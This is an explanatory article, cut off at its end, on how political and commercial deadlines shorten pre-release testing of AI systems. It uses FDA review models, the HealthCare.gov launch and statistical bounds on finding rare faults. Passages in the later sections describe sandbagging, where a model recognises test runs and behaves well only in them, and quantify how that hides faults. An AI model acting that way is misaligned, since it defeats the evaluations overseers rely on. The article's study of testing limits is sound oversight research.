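# How fixed political deadlines affect the testing of AI systems before release

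## Political deadlines and the testing of AI before release

A political deadline is a date or time limit that a legislature, government or official sets for reasons other than whether a system is ready. Governments have long set such deadlines for medicines, weapons and public websites, and they now set them for artificial intelligence (AI). These deadlines affect pre-deployment testing, meaning all the checks of a system's abilities, failures and safeguards that people make before its intended users get it. When the checks need more time than the deadline allows, someone has to test less, move the date, or proceed with incomplete results.

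In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) point out that an agency makes policy by waiting as well as by deciding. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained mostly that it took too long over drugs it eventually approved. Governments usually respond to such delays by setting deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time with a penalty for missing it; without enforcement, a target may change very little. They also note that anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. An official who must choose between meeting a deadline and making a better decision therefore has some reason to meet the deadline.

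### Delivery dates, review clocks and access windows

A delivery date is a political deadline by which a system must be in use. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, opened on 1 October 2013 because officials had fixed that date the year before. According to HHS OIG (2017), the inspector general's office of the US health department, the law required only that insurance coverage begin by 1 January 2014. Some of the people building the site believed that the law required the October date. Unless someone with authority moves a delivery date, the system goes live that day even if testing is unfinished.

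A review clock limits how long a reviewer may take to decide on a submission. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, which the agency worked out with the drug industry and others at the direction of Congress, sets a goal of acting on 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months. For a drug with a new active molecule, the ten months start after a 60-day filing check, so the applicant waits about a year. The FDA can meet the goal by rejecting an application. It may also extend the deadline by three months, once in each round of review, if the applicant submits major new material, such as another safety study.

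An access window is the period in which an outside tester may examine a model before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the US government up to 30 days with certain frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before releasing them to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary and sets no minimum period. A tester in this position cannot delay the release by withholding approval. Once the window closes, the developer can release the model, and the tester has lost the chance to examine it beforehand.

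### What testers do before release

The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names three kinds of AI testing. "Model testing" confirms the abilities that a developer claims, "red teaming" attacks the application, and "field testing" examines how people use it in ordinary life. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on the pilot that followed, in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

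One of the tasks was meal planning. For the ability test, NIST's staff sent the application a preset list of prompts, including a request for a hamburger recipe suitable for someone with a nut allergy. Human red teamers, who could use any wording they liked, tried to get recipes containing ingredients that the user had ruled out. Field testers planned a meal of their own for as long as they liked, then filled in a questionnaire. Testing a frontier model involves much the same basic division of labour, but the subjects are more serious, such as whether the model can write working code for a cyberattack. Much also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools and computing time.

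These kinds of test do not stand in for one another. NIST (2025) published example scores from the pilot on a scale where ten is the highest risk:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each had a different task, but the scores within a row can be compared. The overall score in each row equals the highest of the three, and a different kind of test produced the highest score for each application. A team short of time that dropped field testing would have rated the television guide at 3.55 instead of 4.29, and one that dropped model testing would have rated the meal planner at 3.39 instead of 6.30. Three applications in a pilot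 prove little about frontier models, but they show that leaving out one kind of test can make a system look safer than it would with all three.

Deciding what the results mean then takes longer than an outsider might expect. In the NIST pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. Their first, uncalibrated judgments on whether an application had broken its rules about what to reveal and withhold were 185 yes, 445 no and 111 "unable to determine".

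The next steps are repair and retest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers fixed them. A fix needs its own test, because it may not work or may break something else. Finally, the testers write a report on what they tried, what they found and what they had no time or access to try.

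Once testers have a working version, they can run ability tests, attacks and field trials at the same time, and NIST describes field tests that run alongside the other two. Some work can start before the safeguards exist. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want auditors to examine versions of a model without its guardrails, to learn how bad things could get if the guardrails failed. But testers cannot attack a safeguard or retest a repair until the developer has finished it, and a report released before the retest describes the system as it was before the repair. End-to-end testing, which checks whether all the parts work together, has to wait for the last part. At HealthCare.gov, the team never completed this testing because the parts came too late.

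Suppose a tester plans thirty days with a model: twelve for the first round of tests, eight for the developer to repair the faults, six for the retest and four for the report. If the model arrives twelve days late and the end date stays fixed, eighteen days remain. Doubling the number of testers might at best halve the first round and the retest, which would cut the job to twenty-one days, still three too many. Dropping the shortened retest would save exactly those three days. Extra staff speed up work that can be done in parallel but do little for steps that wait on someone else. These steps come mostly at the end of the schedule, where a late start leaves too little time.

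### Testing depth, risk acceptance and documentation

Deadlines may affect testing depth, meaning how many conditions, trials, attack attempts and rounds of retesting a test includes. An observer can measure depth by counting these in the test plan and the report and comparing the two. In a questionnaire, NIST asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and how much effort it took. The number of days is a poorer measure, since a large team with good access can do more in a week than two people can in a month. Depth also differs from safety, since a shallow test of a harmless system will not show up in accident figures. Carpenter and colleagues separate procedural quality, or how diligently an agency made its decision, from outcome quality, or whether errors and harm followed.

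Risk acceptance is a decision by a named authority to proceed despite known or untested risks. It is easiest to observe where the rules require a signature. US federal systems need an "authorization to operate", in which a senior official takes responsibility for the remaining risk. Four days before HealthCare.gov opened, the head of the agency in charge signed an interim authorization for the site's core system, on condition that staff finish the security tests within six months. Waivers, which are formal permissions to skip or postpone a required test or safeguard, also create a record. The National Law Review reports that US agencies using high-impact AI must publish their waivers with a justification. Much risk acceptance, however, involves no signature. A test drops off the schedule without a formal decision, and outsiders can only infer the choice by comparing the plan with the report.

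Documentation covers what people write down about the testing, when they write it and who may read it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An observer with access to the report can therefore compare its date with the release date. Signing is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A document's contents are harder to judge than its date. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, often leave out methods and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators. Their sample conclusion for a short audit gives the length of the evaluation and the kind of access in the same sentence as the finding.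 Readers need both details to judge how much weight to give a statement such as "we found no evidence".

A deadline may not push all three in the same direction. For example, a rule requiring a report before release may lead to a document that nobody would otherwise have written, even as the testing behind it becomes less thorough.

### Political and commercial dates

Release dates that companies set for themselves put much the same pressure on testing as political deadlines do. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a model can launch on time.

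A company's executives can postpone a launch on their own authority, but a political date has to be changed by legislators or officials, who may have staked their credibility on it. The remedies that Brundage and colleagues discuss (independent audits, conditions on government purchases, insurance terms) work by changing a company's incentives to rush. CGI Federal, the main contractor for HealthCare.gov, told the inspectors that it never asked for a delay because the White House had publicly committed to 1 October. Some government staff feared that a late opening would help members of Congress who wanted to repeal the law. An audit of the contractor would not have removed either concern, because neither was about whether the website worked.

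In practice, government deadlines and company launch dates are hard to separate. The 30 days in the June 2026 order are counted back from a release date that the developer chooses, so the government sets the maximum length of the testing window and the company decides when it ends. If testers run out of time, the cause may be the limit, the launch date, or late delivery of the model, so it helps to ask in each case who could have given them longer.

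### Why the evidence rests on comparison

No study appears to have randomly assigned deadlines to AI evaluations. Such a study could give comparable teams the same model, randomly assign each team two weeks or eight, and count the serious faults each finds. Without one, researchers have to compare projects that differ in more than their deadlines. HealthCare.gov had a fixed deadline and opened badly, but it also had a difficult technical design and uncertain funding, and HHS OIG judged the lack of clear leadership to be the most critical failing. That case alone cannot show how much of the trouble another three months would have prevented.

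Measuring a deadline's effect on testing also requires knowing how long the testers would have taken without it, which organisations seldom record. Carpenter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dean who limits professors to 30 minutes per term paper. The limit makes a large difference to a professor who would otherwise take an hour, but none to one who takes 15 minutes.

The argument therefore has to rely on evidence from fields with longer records, chiefly drugs and weapons, and the comparison has limits. A drug stays much the same after approval. Even some manufacturing changes need the FDA's approval first, and the agency has a separate four-month goal for reviewing them. AI developers update their models often, and Brundage and colleagues found that they frequently do so without having outside assessors re-examine them. An accurate finding can become misleading within days or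 weeks. An extra month of testing before release therefore produces less lasting knowledge about a model than about a drug, which strengthens the case for testing after release as well. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements that US officials signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 cover testing both before and after release.

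Updating also makes mistakes easier to correct. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it for every user at once, which a drug company can't do with pills already in people's homes. This is a fair argument against long delays before release, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, or to harm done in the days before the developer notices.

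A drug's chemistry is the same in a trial as in ordinary use, but an AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Brundage and colleagues list "sandbagging", or strategically poor performance under evaluation, among the behaviours that auditors should investigate with deep access over months. If short tests are especially likely to miss sandbagging, the drug record understates what rushed testing can miss in AI.

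Weapons resemble AI systems in that governments often field them while development and testing are still under way, a practice called concurrency. But a weapon has a specified mission and trained users, and the government that buys it can write the requirements and refuse delivery. An operational test, in which ordinary users try the weapon under realistic conditions, has a list of conditions to work through. A general-purpose model has no such list, so its testers have more trouble telling when they have done enough. Late repairs usually cost more for weapons, because mechanics may have to refit each vehicle or aircraft, while a developer can copy corrected software to all its users. For these reasons, evidence about how officials and testers behave as a deadline approaches probably applies to AI better than any estimate of how much harm the haste caused.

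## Models of how a deadline changes a decision

A mathematical model can compare the same reviewer's decisions with and without a deadline, but it has to simplify the reviewer. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) models an official who can approve a product now or wait for more evidence. Waiting makes a mistake less likely but delays a product that may be good. The paper's main example is drug review, though the mathematics would fit other approvals.

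### The reviewer and the barrier

Each product in the model has a fixed quality μ, which the reviewer does not know. She begins with a belief about it, a normal distribution with mean m and variance s. Evidence then accumulates, and by time t the total is

X(t) = μt + σw(t) + λξt − H(t)

The first two terms represent steady evidence, such as monthly measurements of patients' pain. A better product makes the total rise faster on average, but random noise w(t), scaled by σ, makes that trend harder to see. The other two terms cover sudden harmful events, such as heart attacks. If these happen at an average rate λ with average severity ξ, the reviewer expects harm of λξt by time t. H(t) is the harm that has occurred by then. These two terms therefore raise the total while no harmful events occur and lower it immediately when one does.

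Because the drops are sudden, the reviewer can separate them from the steady evidence, x. Her estimate of quality and the variance that remains around it are

estimate = (m/s + x/σ²) ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

V(t) = 1 ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

The estimate is a weighted average of her starting belief and the test results, and the results gain weight as time passes. The variance falls quickly at first and then slowly. In an invented example where s is 4, σ² is 16 and time is measured in weeks, the variance halves from 4 to 2 in the first four weeks and takes another eight to halve again. Cutting a week from a short review therefore raises the variance more than cutting a week from a long one.

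The reviewer combines the estimate with the balance of expected and actual harm into a running score, γ. She approves the first time the score reaches a barrier:

η(t) = δ(λξ − A) + V(t)F″/(2σ²) + λE[F(γ − Z) − F(γ)]

A is her reward for approving, and δ is the rate at which she discounts later rewards. F is the current value of the case to her, and its curvature, F″, reflects how valuable further evidence could be, so the middle term is the value of waiting. This term shrinks as V(t) falls, so her standard for approval is lower late in the review than early on. The last term is the loss she expects from another harmful event of severity Z while she waits, which favours approving sooner.

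A deadline can be modeled as a bonus D for approving by a set date. In the formula, A becomes A + D, so the barrier drops by δD until the date passes and then jumps back up. The product and the evidence are the same, but the reviewer loses more with each day of waiting, so she accepts weaker evidence. D can represent any benefit of meeting the date, not only cash. Carpenter and colleagues note that when the FDA missed its review goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in industry fees that paid for staff.

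### Faster decisions and more wrong approvals

Carpenter and Grimmer prove that a larger bonus never delays an approval and never reduces the chance of approving a product that falls short of the reviewer's own standard. In their simulations, when the bonus was available for 26 units of time, raising it from 0.5 to 10 cut the average time to approval from 75.8 units to 11.4.

If the date moves back and the bonus keeps its size, the barrier stays low for longer and more products cross it, including bad ones. This differs from the ordinary view that a later deadline allows more testing, because the model's reviewer could always have taken as long as she liked, and evidence reaches her at the same pace whatever the date. A later date may well help a team that can't otherwise finish its tests in time.

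In the simulations, the rate of wrong approvals barely changed at low bonuses, rose steeply between bonuses of 11 and 13, and then levelled off. The units are arbitrary, so these numbers mean nothing outside the model, but the shape of the curve shows how a legislature could misjudge the risk. If it increases the pressure a little and sees no extra mistakes, it may conclude that it can safely go further when it is close to the point where errors rise steeply.

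Timing can also become less predictable. Once the date passes, the barrier jumps and approvals stop for a while, because products that had almost reached the old barrier are well short of the new one. Approvals therefore split into an early group and a late group. FDA approvals do bunch before the deadline. In one simulation, the deadline raised the standard deviation of approval times by only half a percent, from 1,116.81 to 1,122.36. A deadline may therefore fail to make timing more regular, without making it much worse.

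### A worked illustration

The effect is easier to see in a simpler case with invented figures and no option to wait. Approving a good AI system is worth 10, approving a bad one is worth −100, and refusing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the system is bad, approval is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, on average. That is positive only when p is below 10/110, about 9%. If the reviewer gets a bonus of 20 for approving by the date, approval is worth 30 − 110p to the reviewer, and the limit rises to 30/110, about 27%. When a system has a one-in-five chance of being bad, approving it is therefore worth −12 to the public on average but 8 to the reviewer.

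This depends on the assumption in Carpenter and Grimmer's model that the reviewer earns the bonus only by approving. Under the FDA's review clock, a timely refusal also meets the goal. If the reviewer earned the same bonus of 20 for refusing, the bonus would cancel out and the limit would return to 9%.

Such a deadline would still discourage waiting. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, analyse a regulator who can approve, refuse, or wait one period, at a loss of d, to learn for certain whether the product is safe. With the payoffs above, the regulator approves at once if p is below d/100, refuses at once if p is above 1 − d/10, and otherwise waits. When d is 1, these limits are 1% and 90%. When d is 5, they are 5% and 50%. Once d passes about 9, the regulator never waits, approving if p is below 9% and refusing if it is above. Pressure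 to decide therefore produces hasty refusals as well as hasty approvals, whereas pressure to approve raises the limit for approval far above 9%.

A deadline for putting an AI system into use tends to press officials to approve it, because an official who rejects the system on time has still failed to put it into use. By this reasoning, a law requiring an agency to have an AI system running by June is more dangerous than a law requiring the agency to decide by June whether to use it.

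### Visible lateness and hidden error

The illustration assumes that the reviewer counts the full harm of a bad approval. Carpenter and colleagues contrast a missed deadline, which is visible, with harm that appears slowly, if at all, so she may count less of it. If she expects to be blamed for only one bad approval in four, she counts the harm as 25 instead of 100, and her limit rises from 9% to 10/35, or about 29%, without the bonus. With the bonus of 20, it rises to 30/35, or about 86%.

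Cohen and colleagues offer a similar reason why hurried drug regulators seem to err towards approval. Anyone can count approvals as soon as they are made, and drug companies and patient groups usually press for them.

The asymmetry is weaker when a failure would attract wide publicity. The reviewer in Carpenter and Grimmer's model is cautious because she fears a publicised disaster that people could trace to warning signs in her files. An official approving an AI system might fear a leak of medical records for the same reason, but worry much less about a small rise in wrongly refused benefit claims, because people might never connect it with a shortened test.

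### Shortcuts the manager cannot see

Under a deadline, the people who build and test a system may also hide how incomplete their work is, so the reviewer may no longer be looking at honest evidence. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts a case from Robert Austin of Harvard Business School. Developers writing software for a new factory fell behind and took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their own part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later as they had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

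*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models how developers respond to deadlines as a game. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) sets out the game in detail and tests it. Two developers work for one manager. Each has probability p of getting a deadline that she cannot meet without a shortcut, and neither knows the other's deadline. A developer with such a deadline can admit that she is late or take a shortcut that the manager will not detect. Admitting it brings a career penalty C, but only if her colleague appears to be on time. Shortcuts harm both developers by damaging the company's reputation. Each loses Q₁ if one developer takes a shortcut, and a larger amount, Q₂, if both do. C is larger than either Q₁ or Q₂.

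Suppose the colleague is always honest. Admitting lateness then looks bad only if the colleague got a realistic deadline, so the average loss from admitting it is (1 − p)C, while the loss from a shortcut is Q₁. Honesty is the better choice when p exceeds 1 − Q₁/C, which is one half if C is 4 and Q₁ is 2. When p is below this threshold, both developers in the model take a shortcut whenever they face an impossible deadline.

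Austin concludes that a manager can remove the incentive by setting deadlines so aggressive that developers often miss them and lateness loses its stigma. Adding slack, the usual remedy, does not always work. It makes impossible deadlines rarer, but a developer who still gets one has more reason to hide that it can't be met. According to INFORMS, Austin advises managers to plan with generous estimates and give developers separate, tighter targets that few of them regularly meet.

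The argument works only if the developers trust each other to some degree. A colleague who takes shortcuts always appears to be on time, which makes a shortcut the other developer's better choice at any value of p. Austin assumes that above the critical point the pair will settle on honesty because both do better that way.

Basten and colleagues tried the game in two experiments with students in Germany, setting the penalties so that the critical point was one half. In the first, 48 students made abstract choices, and in the second, 124 students worked on small web-programming tasks. The last column of the table below shows shortcuts as a share of all tasks, including those with realistic deadlines.

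| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts when the deadline was unrealistic | Shortcuts among all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choice | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Abstract choice | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Abstract choice | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Abstract choice | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| Programming | 90% | 40% | 36% |

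Basten and colleagues interpret the results as support for Austin's model, with a higher critical point than he predicted. The abstract experiment supports this reading better than the programming experiment does. Students facing an impossible deadline became more honest as such deadlines grew more common, but they also faced many more of them. In the programming experiment, the share of all tasks with a shortcut was highest, at 36%, under the most aggressive policy, though a test that treated each pair of students as one unit showed no significant trend.

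Even if Austin is right about software teams, his remedy is poorly suited to political deadlines. It works by making missed dates ordinary, but missing a launch date that a president has announced to the country would not be ordinary. The main contractor for HealthCare.gov, which never asked for more time, was in the position where, in Austin's model, a developer has the most to lose by admitting a delay. The shortcut in such a case could as easily be a skipped test as a flaw in the code.

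### The case for deadlines

Deadlines may still be useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* acknowledges that reasoned decisions take some time, but unjustified delay harms companies and the public and can undermine trust in the agency. Officials also procrastinate, and Cohen and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that incentives with a deadline can help distinguish useful delay from procrastination. They add that if regulators are already too cautious, rushing them may do more good than harm, even though more people suffer side effects.

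Carpenter and Grimmer likewise say that they have not shown deadlines to be harmful overall. The benefit comes from earlier approval of good products that the reviewer would have approved anyway. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each month of delay to a good system loses 1 unit of benefit and each bad approval does 100 units of harm. A deadline that brings fifty good systems forward by three months gains 150 units, so it is worth having only if it lets through no more than one extra bad system. Whether a deadline is worthwhile therefore depends on the number of extra errors, which the official who sets the date is unlikely to know in advance.

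### One reviewer and a decision that is hard to reverse

Carpenter and Grimmer's model leaves out the reviewer's other cases and any improvement in the product from longer study. It also assumes that a single reviewer both studies the evidence and makes the decision. In AI these roles are often separate. An outside tester gathers evidence during an access window, but the developer decides whether to release. The tester may not have a bonus to earn or a barrier to lower. For her, the deadline only cuts off the evidence early, which leaves V(t) larger than it would have been.

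The model also assumes that approval is irreversible or very hard to reverse. Many AI releases are easier to undo. Suppose a developer can withdraw a bad model after a tenth of the damage, so that a wrong approval causes a loss of 10 instead of 100. The limit without a bonus then rises from 9% to 50%, which is justified because mistakes do less harm. With the bonus of 20, however, the reviewer gains even by approving a system she knows is bad. Easier reversal reduces the harm from each error, but it also gives an official who wants to meet the date less reason to hold back.

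*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) points out that some information appears only once people are using a product. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this with separate thresholds for rejecting a product, adopting it and withdrawing it later. In the model, the regulator requires more confidence to adopt a product than to keep it in use. For products with large public benefits, such as a vaccine in a pandemic, the paper favours earlier approval and a quick move to learning from use.

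Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, the regulator either allows release or first requires a trial with a limited group of users, then uses the results to decide whether to permit wider release or order withdrawal. They cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model. They also describe two earlier models that reach different conclusions about how fast to adopt a technology. Gans finds that faster adoption can be justified if society learns about the harms by using AI and can reverse course. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge of a possible disaster arrives over time whether or not anyone adopts the technology, which is a reason to wait.

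Which model fits depends on the harm. Use by a small group may quickly reveal that a chatbot gives bad advice on benefits, and the agency can then switch it off. Limited use is a poor way to learn whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, because the first clear evidence might be an attack. Withdrawing a system is also harder politically than technically. An official who has promised a working system by a certain date may be as reluctant to withdraw it a week later as she was to postpone it.

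## What a shorter test misses: calculations and experiments

In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, a reviewer who decides early is less certain about the product. When the question is whether an AI system has a rare but serious fault, anyone can calculate how much certainty a shorter test gives up. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent of each other. The chance that N runs all go well is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

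1 − (1 − p)^N

The table below applies this to an invented fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, with a team that makes 2,000 runs a day.

| Days of testing | Runs | Chance of seeing the fault | Upper bound on the failure rate if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 18% | 1 in 667 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 86% | 1 in 6,667 |
| 15 | 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
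| 30 | 60,000 | 99.75% | 1 in 20,000 |

The early days of a test add the most to the chance of seeing the fault. Halving a 30-day test lowers that chance by about 5 percentage points, while halving a 10-day test lowers it by 23.

In practice the team does not know p. If nothing fails, it can calculate the failure rate that would have made N clean runs only 5% likely. That rate, about 3/N, is the 95% upper bound in the last column. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), and calculates that the bound falls below 10% after 29 clean runs, below 1% after 299 and below 0.1% after 2,995. After five clean days, the team in the example still can't rule out one failure in 3,333 runs. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 300 failures daily. After thirty clean days, the upper bound drops to 50 failures a day.

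A deadline that shortens testing matters most for faults that are neither very common nor very rare. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs has an 86% chance of showing up on the first day, so a five-day limit makes almost no difference. A fault that appears once in ten million runs has less than a 1% chance of showing up even in thirty days.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion by measuring the strength of a clean result as evidence, meaning how much more likely it is from a safer system than from a more dangerous one. With 520 test prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from a system with a harm rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%. If both rates are ten times lower, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is very weak evidence. By the same method, five clean days in the example above are 1.6 times as likely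 from a system that fails once in 20,000 runs as from one that fails once in 10,000, and thirty clean days are 20 times as likely.

Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. They work well for common harms but not for very rare ones. If one system causes a harm in fewer than about 14 in a million prompts and another causes it half as often, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response would not double the odds that the system being tested is the safer one. Extending a deadline so that testers can run more of the same prompts would add little evidence about harms that rare.

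### Getting more from a small test

Testers can learn more from each run if they measure how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, because tests use hundreds or thousands of queries while public use runs to billions a day. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model gives an unwanted answer, even if it has not yet given one. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be.

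When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts make a short test useful as a warning, but an error of a factor of ten could mean 300 failures a day instead of 30. In their main test, the method underestimated the worst query's risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model in ways the sample does not reflect.

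### Finding a fault, repairing it and testing again

The calculations so far cover only the detection of faults. Suppose a round of testing takes five days and a repair takes three. In thirty days, a team can test and repair three times, which takes 24 days, and then run a final five-day test. A team with only five days can test once, but has no time to repair the faults it finds and test again.

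Three cycles include only fifteen days of testing, but they would still find the one-in-10,000 fault in time to repair it 95% of the time. Thirty days of uninterrupted testing would raise the chance of finding it to 99.75% but leave no time for repairs.

Confirming that a repair worked is harder. If the repair did nothing, a five-day retest would still have a 37% chance of finding no failures, and it would take fifteen days of testing to reduce that chance to 5%. Testers can avoid most of this delay if they saved the exact input that triggered the failure. If that input makes the unrepaired system fail half the time, there is a 3% chance of five clean replays if the repair did nothing. A hurried team that records the failure but not the input can't run this check. Replaying one input also won't show whether the repair broke something else, so the team still needs some of the longer test.

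### When extra runs add little

The formulas assume that the runs are independent and made under realistic conditions. Suppose a team gets its 10,000 runs by giving the model 100 prompts 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the prompt. The team then has closer to 100 independent trials than 10,000, so if it sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 0.03%.

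Published figures often make this hard to check. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares tests in which developers reported zero or nearly zero occurrences of the behaviour they were looking for. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as a success if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader who treated these totals as the same kind of number in the 3/N formula would get meaningless bounds. If a developer reports 0% without saying how many runs it made, the reader can't calculate a bound.

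Extra runs also add little when the test differs from real use. If a fault appears only in long conversations, a month of testing with single questions will miss it, just as a week would. Collecting realistic cases may then be more useful than spending the same time on further runs.

A more serious problem is that models can, as Kaur notes, deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. Suppose a model with the one-in-10,000 fault recognises nine test runs in ten and behaves well in those runs. Only the remaining tenth can reveal the fault, so the chance of seeing it in five days of testing falls from 63% to 10%, and in thirty days from 99.75% to 45%. If the model recognises every run, no amount of this kind of testing will find the fault. More generally, Kaur points out that when a single decision about how to behave under test determines all of a model's answers, even a million answers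 reveal only that decision.

### Attempts, computing time and measured ability

The number of attempts also affects what a test appears to show about a model's abilities. A model that completes a task half the time scores 50% on a single try. In four tries, it will succeed at least once 94% of the time and succeed in all four only 6% of the time. The 94% figure matters more for dangerous abilities because someone misusing the model can try again, so a test with one try per task can understate the danger. Such a test can also overstate reliability for an agency that relies on the model to handle benefit claims, where the 6% figure matters more.

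*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between how often AI models succeed at least once and how often they succeed consistently. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, and with several tries each could solve at least one variant in every group. When these five had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%. Among all 18 models, the gap ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

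The failure rates probably exaggerate what an ordinary user would see, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries. The fall from about 97% to 86% is still informative, because it compares the same models on the same material. Measuring it also takes little time. One pass through the questions takes 544 runs and four take 2,176, so a team making 2,000 runs a day would save less than a day by dropping the repeats.

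Other repeated tests take far longer. Jones and colleagues found that many queries a model nearly always refuses have a small chance of getting through. If that chance is 1%, a tester who tries once will almost certainly record a refusal, while one who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of getting through at least once. In one experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, for a total of at least a million. Collecting that many at 2,000 a day would take at least 500 days.

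A team with too little time or computing power therefore has to choose where to spend it. Jones and colleagues tested whether their forecasts could help with this choice. An automated attacker could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better, more expensive one, and the researchers used the forecasts to predict which option would find the riskiest query. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the true difference in risk was more than a hundredfold, they were right 79% of the time. A short preliminary test can therefore help a team use its remaining days better, though only modestly when the options are close.

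Extra computing time per answer also helps some abilities more than others. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved results there much less than on text and symbols. A tester with a small computing budget therefore can't correct for it by adding the same amount to every score. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, reviews a wider set of measurements and warns that tests with a fixed computing budget can understate systems' abilities or rank them incorrectly. Costa treats a score as the joint result of the model, the version of the test, the prompting, the computing budget, the method of judging and the date. If a hurried report leaves out the budget and the prompting, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing.

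### Work that needs elapsed time

In the detection formula, the chance of finding the fault depends on the number of runs, and the number of days matters only because it limits how many runs the team can make. A team with six times the computing power could make 60,000 runs in five days and have the same 99.75% chance of finding the fault as the slower team has in thirty. Spending more on computing power can almost completely make up for having less time when the tests are short and automated, but not when a single run is long. A test of whether an AI agent stays within its instructions over a week of continuous work takes a week to produce its first result, however many computers the testers have.

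Expert study is harder to speed up. Kaur compares ordinary test prompts with a hypothetical expert campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails to break a system, that failure is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would be for a harm rate of one in 1,000. Skilled work can therefore save many runs, but it takes expert hours, some of them spent learning how the particular model behaves. More experts can explore more possibilities in parallel, but each still needs that learning time.

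A high success rate alone does not show that the experts' time was well spent. If a team breaks 90% of dangerous systems and 90% of acceptable ones, it cannot learn from a failed attack which kind it is testing. Experts could usefully try their methods on models whose weaknesses they already know before a short access window opens, since this does not require the new model.

Field trials take time because people change how they use a system. Staff may check every answer in the first week and hardly any by the fourth. A five-day trial would miss this change even with six times as many users.

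Repairs are also hard to speed up. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist, argued in the 1970s that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, cites his rule at the start but also finds some evidence that deadlines can help, because people often work faster when time is short.

### People who test against the clock

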